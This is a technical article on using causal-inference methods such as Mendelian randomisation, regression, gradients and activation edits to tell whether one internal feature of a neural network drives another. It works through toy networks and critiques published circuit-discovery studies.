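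6. Repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. If a feature looks just as convincing in the untrained copy, it is not evidence of anything the model learned.

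## What the wiring settles and where hidden common causes sit

A language model computes its activations in a fixed order, which rules out many causal directions that correlations leave open. Let $A$ be a feature in layer 10 and $B$ a feature in layer 15. $A$ is already final by the time the network computes $B$, so $B$ cannot influence it. If the two correlate across prompts, then $A$ influences $B$, or something earlier influences both features, or both explanations are true. In the earlier example, three causal models explained the correlation of 0.6 equally well. If $X$ comes from the earlier layer, the computation order rules out the model in which $Y$ drives $X$.

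### The order of computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer usually adds two results to the residual stream at each token position, one from an attention block and one from an MLP block. In models that generate text, the attention block copies information only from the streams at the same and earlier positions. The MLP block uses only the stream at its own position. So $A$ can influence $B$ within one forward pass (one run of the network over a text) only if the network computes $A$ at an earlier stage than $B$ and at the same or an earlier token position.

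| Where the features are | Possible influence |
|---|---|
| A in layer 10, B in layer 15, same token | A on B |
| A in layer 10, B in layer 15 on a later token | A on B |
| A in layer 10, B in layer 15 on an earlier token | None |
| Both in layer 10, on any tokens | None |

"Layer 10" has to mean one point in the computation. If a model runs attention before the MLP block, as many do, a feature of the attention output can influence a feature of the MLP output in the same layer. Two features of the same activation vector cannot influence each other. They may correlate strongly, but the correlation comes from earlier in the network or from the way the SAE computes its features.

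A known order removes the ambiguity of Markov equivalence. Ten features that are all adjacent to one another have $10!$ possible causal orders, but if each comes from a different layer, only one order is left. Howey and colleagues got a similar benefit by forbidding arrows out of cancer. However, the order determines only which arrows are possible. Ten features in ten layers allow 45 arrows, each present or absent, so about 35 trillion graphs fit the order. For a pair of features, we therefore usually need to find out only whether the edge exists, which takes just one of the two tests in two-way Mendelian randomisation.

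### Where direction stays open

Layer order settles the direction of influence within one forward pass, but a chatbot's answer takes many passes. The activations on token 20 determine which token the model writes next, and the model then processes that new token starting from the first layer. A feature in layer 15 can therefore influence a feature in layer 10 one token later. Over a whole answer, a feature for doubt and a feature for apologetic wording could each raise the other. If a researcher averages both features over the answer, layer order no longer settles the direction.

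In an ordinary transformer, this backward route goes only through the generated tokens, because layer 10 otherwise receives input only from lower layers. A researcher can block it by feeding the model the same fixed text with and without an edit.

The problem is worse in recurrent networks, which update the same units repeatedly, with each update depending on the previous state. Unit $A$ at step 3 can influence unit $B$ at step 4, while $B$ at step 3 influences $A$ at step 4. Labelling each unit with its step restores an order, but then "does $A$ drive $B$?" becomes a separate question for every pair of steps.

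Concepts that appear in several layers also have no fixed order. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". Using a separate feature dictionary for each layer, they found that Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and that features for the city and the country then reinforced each other in turn through later layers. Each arrow runs from an earlier layer to a later one, but at the level of concepts, Copenhagen and Denmark drive each other.

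The order of features inside the network need not match the order of events in the world, either. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, traced features through GPT-2 small and found a path from a layer 8 feature for eating food to a layer 9 feature for hunger or thirst, and then to another feature for eating in layer 10. People usually get hungry before they eat, but a network that reads a sentence about a meal can represent the meal first.

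### Reading edges off the weights

Since the wiring is known, researchers can also use its weights to calculate how strongly one feature affects another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) do this by replacing each activation vector with the sum of its SAE features and the SAE's error, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The features and errors at particular token positions become the nodes of a graph.

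Their method compares two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and an outcome $m$, here the model's preference for "are" over "is". For an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, they ask what value $d$ would take if $u$ had its value from the plural prompt while every node between them kept its value from the singular one. The edge's weight is the effect of this change in $d$ on $m$. One run of the network per edge would be far too slow, so they approximate the weight with derivatives:

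$$\text{weight}(u \to d) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u_{\text{plural}} - u_{\text{singular}}),$$

where $\partial d/\partial u$ treats the nodes in between as constants. If $u$ differs by 2 between the prompts and the derivatives are 0.3 and 0.5, the weight is 0.3. The arrowhead comes entirely from the wiring, because the derivative of an earlier node with respect to a later one is zero. The weight measures an effect on the output, so an edge can be missing from the circuit even when $u$ strongly affects $d$, if $d$ itself does little to $m$.

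Leaving aside the earliest third of the network, where features respond to particular words, circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma 2 2B accounted for most of the models' preference for the correct verb. But performance fell severely when Marks and colleagues removed the SAE errors for the residual stream from these circuits, so much of what the models needed was in the part of the activations that the features do not describe.

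Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, build attribution graphs, which show how features combine on a single prompt. Their features come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to imitate the MLP blocks' computation. For the prompt under study, they keep the attention patterns (how much each token reads from each earlier one) at the values the model actually used, do the same for the model's rescaling steps, and add error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. With those fixed, the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes,

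$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of node $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. If only two nodes feed into $t$, one with activity 2 and weight 0.3 and the other with activity 1 and weight −0.1, the input is 0.5. Each term is one edge, and no correlation across prompts enters the calculation.

These edges describe the model with its transcoder and frozen attention, so Ameisen and colleagues tested them by editing features in the real model. The graph's measure of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second feature changed when the first was ablated. One layer after an edit, the predicted and real changes in activations pointed in similar directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

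Calculating edges that hold for all prompts is harder. Because features interact through the shared residual stream, almost every pair in a permissible order has some weight between them, and the weight can be large even if the two features are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. One of their remedies multiplies the weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This removes many meaningless connections, but it partly replaces the weights with correlation as evidence for an edge, so some pairs with tiny weights rank highly because they are so often active together.

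### Estimating edges by regression

Yin and colleagues take a cheaper route. Their method, CircuitLasso, takes the direction of every edge from the order of computation and uses regression to decide which edges exist. For layers $i$ and $j$, with $i$ earlier, it collects the feature values on many prompts in matrices $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ and solves

$$\min_{W}\ \lVert Z_j - W^{\top} Z_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_1.$$

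The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones become the edges. The method needs only a record of the activations, with no edits or gradients.

On a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors per task on average, counting both missed and false edges. The best gradient-based method, EAP-ig, made 2.98 and took three times as long. Both error counts are high, because the benchmark's 16 synthetic networks have only 3.3 true edges each on average. CircuitLasso missed 1.9 of them and EAP-ig missed 1.65, or around half in each case. The edges connected large components, such as attention and MLP outputs, rather than SAE features.

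Applied to SAE features in GPT-2 small, the regression produced an edge from a feature for hunger or thirst in layer 11 to one for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider this edge spurious and think the two features probably occurred together in many sentences. The edge's direction fits the wiring, since layer 11 can influence layer 12 and not the reverse. But the regression can't distinguish one feature influencing another from both occurring in the same text. Yin and colleagues recognised the problem from the features' labels, and the edge would have looked real if those labels had seemed related.

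### Where hidden common causes sit

Every pair of features in a forward pass has a common cause, because both depend on the prompt. The hunger and "-self" features could correlate just because the same sentences contained both. The residual stream gives this shared information many routes, because whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something removes it. A feature in layer 5 can therefore influence $A$ in layer 10 and also reach $B$ in layer 15 without passing through $A$.

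Other influences, such as SAE errors, are harder to include in an analysis because the dictionary has no feature for them. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled capitalisation and spelling. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal features got their input. If two refusal features both took input from such an error, they would be correlated, and no recorded variable would explain the correlation.

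Attention can have the same effect. When a head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) starts reading from a different token, every feature that depends on its output can change at once. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The attribution graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step took place in the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

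Inactive features can matter too. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for well-known people and places suppress features that represent being unable to answer. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so an ordinary attribution graph omits them, even though their inactivity helps explain why the model answers.

Unlike a person's unmeasured diet, a common cause inside the network is hidden only because the chosen set of features leaves it out. A researcher can record every activation, but adjusting for all the earlier ones does not solve the problem, because $A$ is an exact function of them. Among prompts on which they are all equal, $A$ is equal too, so there is no variation in $A$ to compare with $B$.

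### A toy network

A network with two inputs illustrates the difficulty. Let $s$ and $t$ be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. For instance, $s$ might be 1 when a prompt mentions France, and $t$ might be 1 when it is a question. An early layer computes $A = s + 0.5t$, and a later layer computes $B = 2s + gA$. Suppose that $g$, the effect of $A$ on $B$, is 0.

The variance of $A$ is $0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.3125$ and its covariance with $B$ is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. Regressing $B$ on $A$ therefore gives a slope of $0.5/0.3125 = 1.6$, with a correlation of 0.89. The slope and correlation come from $s$, which feeds into both $A$ and $B$.

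Two other rules produce exactly the same data. In one, $B$ causes $A$, through $A = 0.5B + 0.5t$. In the other, $A$ causes $B$, and $B$ is 2 when $A$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

| s | t | A | B | 0.5B + 0.5t | 2 if A is at least 1, else 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

The fifth column matches $A$ on every row and the sixth matches $B$. The wiring excludes the rule in which $B$ causes $A$, because the network computes $A$ first. It does not exclude the threshold rule, because a network needs only two ordinary hidden units to compute $4\max(0, A - 0.5) - 4\max(0, A - 1)$, which gives the right values of $B$ on these four inputs. More prompts don't help, since the table already includes all four possible inputs. A random change to $A$ would distinguish the two remaining explanations.

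Adjusting for the common cause does not distinguish them either. Among prompts with $s = 0$, $A$ is sometimes 0 and sometimes 0.5, but $B$ is always 0. With $s = 1$, $B$ is always 2. So the adjusted slope is zero, which is correct for the network with $g = 0$. But the threshold rule produces the same table and so the same adjusted slope, even though $A$ is then the only direct cause of $B$.

Other values of $g$ also produce misleading slopes, because the slope is always $1.6 + g$. If $g = -1$, raising $A$ by 1 lowers $B$ by 1, but the slope is $+0.6$. If $g = -1.6$, $A$ and $B$ are uncorrelated even though $A$ strongly affects $B$. A researcher who tests only correlated pairs of features would never examine this edge.

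### What determinism does to faithfulness

A graph-learning algorithm that searched for independences missed a true edge in Verma and Pearl's chain with one deterministic link. It misses more in the toy network. If we record $s$, $t$, $A$ and $B$, still with $g = 0$, the true graph has arrows from $s$ and $t$ to $A$, and from $s$ to $B$. This graph correctly implies that $A$ and $B$ are independent given $s$, but the data contain two independences that it does not imply: $s$ is independent of $B$ given $A$, and of $A$ given $B$. Both hold because the value of either $A$ or $B$ reveals $s$, which then cannot vary.

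An algorithm that removes a link whenever it finds such an independence would remove all three links among $s$, $A$ and $B$, even though these variables correlate at 0.89 or more. Only the link between $t$ and $A$ would be left. PC is the best-known algorithm of this type, and *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) warns that it is unsound when variables are deterministic functions of one another.

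A better search over the same variables can't fix this, because no graph fits the independences exactly. In any causal graph, if $s$ separates $A$ from $B$ and $A$ separates $s$ from $B$, then $B$ must be unconnected to both. But in the data, $B$ clearly depends on both. *Factored space models* (2024) makes the same argument about an average. Let $Y$ be the mean of several numbers $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and let $Z$ be $Y$ plus noise. Once either the mean or the full set of individual numbers is known, the other gives no further information about $Z$, yet $Z$ depends on both. An SAE feature is a summary of this kind, since the SAE computes it from the thousands of entries of an activation vector.

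Some algorithms test for deterministic relations and treat them separately. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reports that several of these still recover the graph only up to an equivalence class. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) explains that the parents of a deterministic variable can replace it in any conditional distribution, so observation alone cannot show whether the variable itself matters. Interventions are needed to break the tie between the variable and its parents.

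In practice, researchers who fit graphs to features rarely see exact determinism, because they record a small part of the network and the rest looks like noise. The residual in Yin and colleagues' regression is the difference between the network's real computation and the best linear approximation, and it includes everything the chosen features leave out. They state that it is not random noise. Such a residual can restore faithfulness, but the residuals of different features need not be independent. In the toy network, leaving out $s$ would remove the troublesome independences and make $s$ a hidden common cause of $A$ and $B$.

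### A causal graph within a single layer

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, use a method that ignores the order of computation. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets and averaged the layer 12 activations over all the tokens in each question. An SAE turned each average into 256 features, exactly 13 of which were active. For each dataset, they fitted a graph to the 64 features that were active most often.

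The feature values form a matrix $C$ with one row per question, and the weights $W$ are fitted so that $C \approx CW$. One penalty keeps most weights at zero and another discourages loops. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows, which Meherab and colleagues interpret as causal dependencies between concepts.

None of those arrows can represent one feature influencing another within the network, because all 64 features are computed from the same averaged vector, taken from a single layer. The correlations behind the arrows must come from the questions and the first 12 layers, or from the SAE. The SAE creates some dependence because it allows exactly 13 active features, so one feature can become active only if another becomes inactive.

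Meherab and colleagues support the causal reading with an ablation test, but they run it on the fitted equations and never edit the network. For feature $i$, they set its column in $C$ to zero, recompute $CW$, and measure the average change in the features that $i$ points to. Because the equations are linear, the change in feature $j$ on a given question is exactly $c_i W_{ij}$, the value of feature $i$ times the fitted weight. The test therefore only repeats results already contained in the fit.

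Doing the same in the toy network gives a wrong estimate of $A$'s effect on $B$. A line fitted to $A$ and $B$ has a slope of 1.6, and the average value of $A$ is 0.75. Setting $A$ to zero in the fitted equation therefore lowers $B$ by 1.2 on average, but doing so in the network itself does not change $B$.

Their Causal Fidelity Score compares the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows to 20 randomly chosen ones. It pairs each top feature with one of the random ones, divides the top feature's ablation effect by the random feature's, caps each ratio at 10, and averages the ratios.

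| How the 20 features were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the fitted graph | 5.654 |
| Highest variance | 3.382 |
| Largest activations | 2.479 |
| At random | 1.032 |

Meherab and colleagues call the second row "ROME-style", after a well-known method for locating facts in a model, but they acknowledge that it only ranks features by variance. The top row has an advantage because it uses the same fitted graph to choose features and to measure their effects. Many of the random features have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches the limit of 10. If that happened in half the comparisons and the other ratios averaged 1.3, the score would be 5.65. Meherab and colleagues note that many ratios reach the limit and suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows. Comparisons between random features should also reach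 the limit fairly often and raise the average well above 1, so the random baseline's reported score of 1.032 for all three datasets is puzzling.

The scores show that some features have more and larger weights than others in the fitted graph. They could help researchers choose features to study, but they are not evidence that any feature influences another. Getting that evidence would require editing a feature in GPT-2 Medium and measuring features in a later layer.

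### Why a regression slope misses the effect of an edit

Guo and colleagues analyse the difference between what a regression predicts and what an edit to the network does. The network function they constructed in their proof agrees with the real one on every natural prompt but responds differently to edits. The toy network has a simple counterpart. In the toy data, $A - s - 0.5t$ is always zero, so

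$$B = 2s + k\,(A - s - 0.5t)$$

gives the same values of $B$ for any $k$. If an experimenter raises $A$ by 1 and leaves $s$ and $t$ alone, $B$ rises by $k$, which could be 5 or −100. The data alone allow every possible effect, because the edit changes $A - s - 0.5t$, which never varies across natural prompts.

Guo and colleagues had the same problem with the steering edits in their experiments. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most eleven prompts. Eleven activation vectors can differ in at most ten dimensions, out of thousands, and nearly all of the typical steering edit lay outside those ten. A larger sample would cover more dimensions, but not necessarily the edit's direction.

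With access to the weights, the effect can be calculated. Let $F(x)$ be the outcome as a function of the activations $x$, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the edit. For small edits, the average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^\top \nabla F(x)\big],$$

which takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. A linear probe, on the other hand, predicts a change $\rho$, its slope times the average change in the feature. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between them has exactly three parts:

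$$\rho - \alpha = \text{omitted-variable term} + \text{Stein residual} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}.$$

The omitted-variable term comes from variables that vary with the feature across prompts but stay fixed during the edit. It accounts for the whole gap in the toy network with $g = 0$. On prompts where $A$ is higher by 1, $s$ is higher by 0.8 on average, and the network multiplies $s$ by 2. The probe therefore predicts a change of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ from an edit that has no effect.

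The Stein residual arises when the outcome is a curved function of the activations, so that the slope across prompts differs from the average of the slopes at the individual prompts. In a smooth version of the threshold rule, $B$ climbs from 0 to 2 as $A$ goes from 0.6 to 0.9 and is flat elsewhere. The slope across prompts is again 1.6. But $A$ takes only the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where the curve is flat, so $\alpha$ is zero.

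The edit–gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity to it vary together. Suppose a feature is 1 on a tenth of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the outcome's slope with respect to it is 2 where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere. Ablating the feature changes it by −0.1 on average, and the average slope is 0.2, so multiplying the averages gives an effect of −0.02. The actual average effect is ten times larger, $0.1 \times (-1) \times 2 = -0.2$. Steering by a constant makes this covariance zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

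Guo and colleagues calculated $\alpha$ for steering features in the four pairs of model and SAE. When they selected features with a standard statistical method, $\alpha$ had a median size of only 2.8–4.6% of the probe's slope. When they selected features for their large probe slopes, the slope was a median of roughly 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering edit, while $\alpha$ matched that effect almost exactly.

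The probes predicted the sign of an ablation's effect correctly only 17–35% of the time, against 91–97% for gradients, partly because the scoring counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probes predicted practically no change for about a third of the selected features, although the gradient showed an effect. Most of these features were never active on the last token, the only one the probes read. A probe that averages over all tokens largely fixes this problem, but it still overstates the effects.

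The outcome in these experiments was the probability of the model's answer, but the same algebra would apply to a later feature's value before thresholding, because that value is also a smooth function of earlier activations. So for small changes, a researcher can use the gradient to determine whether an edge exists on a given prompt without running an experiment.

The gradient is less reliable for larger changes. Guo and colleagues steered features by up to five times the largest value observed for each. At that size, the real effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. In the toy network, the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero on all four inputs, both when $g = 0$ and under the smooth threshold rule. Yet under the threshold rule, adding 0.5 to $A$ on a prompt where it is 0.5 raises $B$ from 0 to 2.

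## Choosing a source of random variation

To test whether a feature $A$ drives a later feature $B$, an experimenter needs something that changes $A$ at random. The main candidates are edits to the prompt, edits to the activations, the random seed of a training run, and the random choice of training data. All four can satisfy the independence assumption, because the experimenter can choose with a random number generator. They differ in what they change besides $A$, which determines whether the exclusion assumption is plausible.

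Sources of random variation also differ in their experimental unit, which is whatever receives one random assignment. When prompts or activations are edited, the unit is a prompt, and a single model can process thousands. When the seed or training data varies, the unit is usually a whole trained model, so running 10,000 prompts through one model still gives only one observation of its seed's effect.

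| Source of variation | Unit | Relevance: does it change A? | Independence | Exclusion: does it reach B only through A? | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Prompt | Often, but needs checking | Holds if the edit is random | Usually fails | How does a change in the text affect A and B? |
| Activation edit | Prompt | Yes, if the edit is large enough | Holds if the edit is random | Plausible if the edit changes only A | Does A affect B in this model? |
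| Training seed | Trained model | Yes, but in no predictable direction | Holds | Fails | How much do features vary between training runs? |
| Inclusion of training data | Usually a trained model | Often weakly | Holds if inclusion is random | Usually fails | How do the data affect which features a model learns? |

### Random edits to the prompt

The toy network from the discussion of wiring shows when a prompt edit works as an instrument. In that network, $A = s + 0.5t$ and $B = 2s + gA$, where $s$ marks a mention of France and $t$ marks a question. If a coin flip decides whether the prompt mentions France, the mention raises $A$ by 1 and $B$ by $2 + g$, so the ratio estimate is $2 + g$, which is 2 too high. If the coin flip instead decides whether the prompt is a question, $A$ rises by 0.5 and $B$ by $0.5g$, so the ratio estimate is $g$, which is correct.

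The second edit is valid because $t$ affects $B$ only through $A$. In a real language model, it is hard to know whether an edit has this property. Changing "Oslo" to "Paris" alters the activations at that token from the first layer onwards, and attention can carry the change to later tokens by many routes. Comparing the two versions of the prompt gives a sound estimate of the city's effects on $A$ and $B$, but dividing the effect on $B$ by the effect on $A$ doesn't give the effect of $A$ on $B$.

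Running several edits can reveal a problem, as the ratios of $2+g$ and $g$ do here, but doesn't show which edit to trust. The ratios can also disagree when every instrument is valid. Zhao (2021), in *Leverage Mendelian Randomization to Learn Meaningful Representations (LMR×2)*, gives the example of variants that raise the supposed cause through different biological pathways, each with its own effect on the outcome. A feature that merges two concepts could behave this way, since one edit might raise it through the first concept and another through the second. A single coin flip also can't separate the effects of hundreds of features that all change together. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) addresses a version of this problem, in which researchers have only a few instruments for a cause with many dimensions and must first learn a simpler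 representation of it.

An edit can also fail to change the supposed cause. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a network that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. A probe on its first layer estimated how much of the task the robot had completed, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Changing "pear" to "apple" in the instruction while keeping the image the same hardly affected the estimate. The probe probably used only the image. A new probe, trained at layer 10 on examples that included altered instructions, did respond to the change, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data was only 0.33.

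Researchers can try to make prompt edits more selective. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite texts to change one concept at a time. They kept a rewrite only if, by the model's assessment, the target concept had changed and at most one or two others had. In their example, a headache "that gets worse in the light" becomes a headache "since this morning". The rewrite removes the sensitivity to light but also adds when the headache began.

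The filter would also bias estimates of effects, making the target concept look less influential than it is. If the concept influences three others, a successful rewrite changes all four, and the filter rejects it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used the rewrites to learn graphs of concepts that the model reports finding in a text, so their graphs don't describe features in its activations.

### DeepMR: mutations as edits to the input

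Malina, Cizin and Knowles (2022), in *Deep mendelian randomization*, applied Mendelian randomisation to neural networks using edits to the input. Their networks take a stretch of DNA and predict several genomic marks, which are measurements such as how strongly different proteins bind there. They studied transcription factors, proteins that help switch genes on and off. The binding of one transcription factor can affect whether another binds nearby, and Malina and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the binding of several has learned which ones affect the others.

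DeepMR uses a change to one letter of the DNA as the instrument. The supposed cause is the network's prediction for one protein, and the outcome is its prediction for another. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw DNA sequences at random and record the network's predictions for both proteins.
2. Make every possible single-letter change to each sequence. A sequence of 100 letters has 300, since each letter can become any of three others.
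3. Calculate how much each mutation changes the two predictions, and keep the mutations that clearly change the supposed cause.
4. For each sequence, treat the remaining mutations as instruments and estimate a local effect, for example with MR-Egger.
5. Combine the local effects into a global one, allowing the true effect to vary between sequences.

The method takes a random sample of sequences but uses all the mutations rather than sampling them. Independence holds because the experimenter imposes each mutation and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged.

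DeepMR also uses training seeds, but to measure uncertainty. Malina and colleagues trained several copies of each network from different random starting weights, and treated a mutation's effect as uncertain if the copies gave different values for it. These uncertainty estimates tended to be too small, so the researchers recommend correcting them with validation data.

#### The simulation

Malina and colleagues first tested DeepMR on simulated data with known effects. The supposed cause was the binding of a protein called GATA, and the outcome was the binding of TAL1. A third protein, SOX2, could act as a hidden common cause. The DNA sequences were 100 random letters long, and each protein's preferred pattern, or motif, had a 50% chance of being inserted into any sequence. If $p_e$, $p_o$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities that GATA, TAL1 and SOX2 bind, the expected measurements for GATA and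 TAL1 were

$$c_e = \alpha p_e + 20p_c + 25z + 1, \qquad c_o = \alpha\gamma\,p_o\,p_e + 30p_c + 25z + 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is about 100, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of GATA's effect on TAL1. In each simulation, $\gamma$ came from one of two groups, centred on 1 and 10. The variable $z$ is a coin flip unrelated to the sequence. Malina and colleagues created four scenarios by including or leaving out the terms in $p_c$ and $z$, and ran 50 simulations of each. They added random noise to the measurements, then transformed them to make the noise more even. They then trained small networks on 10,000 sequences and ran DeepMR on 1,000 others.

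The table gives the results. Coverage is the share of intervals that contained the true effect. Malina and colleagues estimated the global effects with a simple average of the ratios and with MR-Egger.

| Hidden common cause | Simple average: accuracy ($R^2$) | Simple average: coverage | MR-Egger: accuracy ($R^2$) | MR-Egger: coverage | Coverage of local effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
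| Coin flip | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| SOX2 binding | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Coin flip and SOX2 binding | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The coin flip should not bias the estimates, because no mutation can change it. SOX2 binding is a more serious problem, because a mutation in SOX2's motif changes both measurements without involving GATA, which violates exclusion. Before the transformation, a mutation that lowers $p_c$ by 0.1 lowers $c_e$ by 2 and $c_o$ by 3, a ratio of 1.5 whatever $\gamma$ is. A mutation in GATA's motif gives a ratio of $\gamma p_o$, which is about 10 when $\gamma$ is 10 and TAL1 is almost certain to bind. Mixing in the SOX2 mutations therefore makes strong effects look weaker, which fits the underestimates Malina and colleagues saw with this kind of confounding.

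MR-Egger doesn't fully solve this problem, because its InSIDE assumption fails for mutations that act on a hidden common cause. With both common causes present, its accuracy fell to 0.78.

Malina and colleagues conclude that coverage declines when a common cause depends on the sequence. For global effects, coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.86 with the simple average, but only from 1.00 to 0.98 with MR-Egger. Average local coverage was 0.87 both with and without SOX2 confounding, below the 0.95 that the intervals should achieve, though more of the simulations with confounding had very low coverage.

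The global results are also less impressive than they look. Each interval extends two standard deviations on either side of the estimate, but these standard deviations measure variation between sequences, so the interval can be much wider than the uncertainty about the average. The true effects came from two well-separated groups, so a method could get a high $R^2$ mainly by telling strong effects from weak ones.

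#### Four proteins in stem cells

Malina and colleagues then applied DeepMR to BPNet, an existing network design that predicts the binding of Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four proteins involved in turning mature cells back into stem cells. They trained five copies, sampled 2,000 sequences and estimated the effect of each protein on each of the others. Oct4 and Sox2 had strong positive effects on each other and on Nanog, as BPNet's developers had proposed, but the effects on Nanog varied so much between sequences that the range included zero. The estimates also suggested that Sox2 affects Klf4 more than Klf4 affects Sox2, which Malina and colleagues left for future experiments to test.

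The agreement with earlier work is limited support, because BPNet's developers had used the same data and network design. The two-way effect between Oct4 and Sox2 is also ambiguous. Both proteins can bind to a combined motif, and a mutation there could directly lower the predicted binding of both. DeepMR would then estimate an effect in each direction even if neither protein influenced the other.

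DeepMR studies a network's outputs, and its estimates describe what the network has learned about biology, not causes inside the network. A network of this type computes all its predictions in parallel from shared layers, so the prediction for Oct4 never feeds into the prediction for Nanog. Any effect of a mutation on the Nanog prediction therefore bypasses the Oct4 prediction, which is the supposed cause.

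#### Later work

*Multi-modal single-cell foundation models via dynamic token adaptation* (2025) combines similar ideas with a model's internal representations. Its model represents each gene in a cell as a vector. The researchers replaced 100 letters of DNA at the start of the gene GATA4 with random ones and measured how much the vectors for other genes changed. They used the changes to predict which genes GATA4 regulates, but didn't treat the mutations as instruments or calculate a ratio.

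*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025) uses SAE features as the outcomes of randomised experiments in the outside world, including a trial in ecology. Searching for affected features requires many tests. With 16,000 features and a 5% significance threshold, about 800 would appear to respond even if the treatment did nothing. Neither project estimates the effect of one internal feature on another.

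### Random edits to activations

Changing $A$ directly avoids most of the problems with prompt edits. The instrument can be the random choice of a donor prompt for an interchange intervention, a coin flip that decides whether to steer, or random noise added along $A$'s direction.

In the toy network, adding 1 to $A$ changes $B$ by exactly $g$, because $s$ and $t$ stay the same. Likewise, an edit inside a language model leaves the text and all earlier computation unchanged, so it can't affect $B$ through them. Exclusion now depends on whether the edit changes only $A$ at the point where the experimenter makes it. This is still an assumption, since $A$'s direction may carry other information, but it is much narrower than assuming that a change of wording affects $B$ only through $A$.

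Donor swaps need a control, because any replacement disturbs the activations somewhat. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced part of the final token's activations with the corresponding part from either a paraphrase or a text with a different meaning. The paraphrases changed the model's output much less. In a test of two features, a donor prompt on which $A$ has nearly the same value as on the original prompt could serve as a similar control.

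Unlike a person in a clinical trial, a prompt can go through the model both with and without the edit. The two runs have the same text and the same activations before the edit, so comparing them removes confounding by the prompt even without randomisation. Choosing donors and edit sizes at random is still useful because it avoids introducing a pattern. The result is the average effect on $B$ of a particular kind of edit to $A$, in one model and over a stated set of prompts.

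### Whether features have to be random in origin

One objection is that changing a feature at random after training is too different from Mendelian randomisation. Gene variants are random from the start, whereas a model's features all come from the same training run. If $A$ and $B$ developed together, perhaps because each made the other more useful, changing $A$ at random afterwards doesn't make its origin random.

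The right source of random variation depends on the question. Whether $A$ affects $B$ in a finished model is a question about fixed weights. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) formalises this by treating a trained network as a causal model whose variables are the values computed during a run. An intervention replaces one of these values with another. Training determined the weights that connect $A$ to $B$, but those weights are the same on every prompt, so they can't make a coin flip correlate with anything else that influences $B$. They therefore can't confound the comparison.

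Genetics has the same distinction. Evolution shaped the genes that control cholesterol together with those that build arteries, but this doesn't invalidate a study that compares people who inherited different variants. Zhao describes Mendelian randomisation as causal inference based on randomness in inheritance. The method requires chance to determine who carries a variant, not how the gene arose.

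A feature's origin does matter when asking how a model came to have it. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish why a model gave a certain output from why it developed that behaviour. They cite research on neurons that respond to only one class of image. Researchers had hoped these neurons would make networks easier to interpret, but later work found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training. Editing such a neuron in the finished network could reveal the harm, but not when or why the neuron formed.

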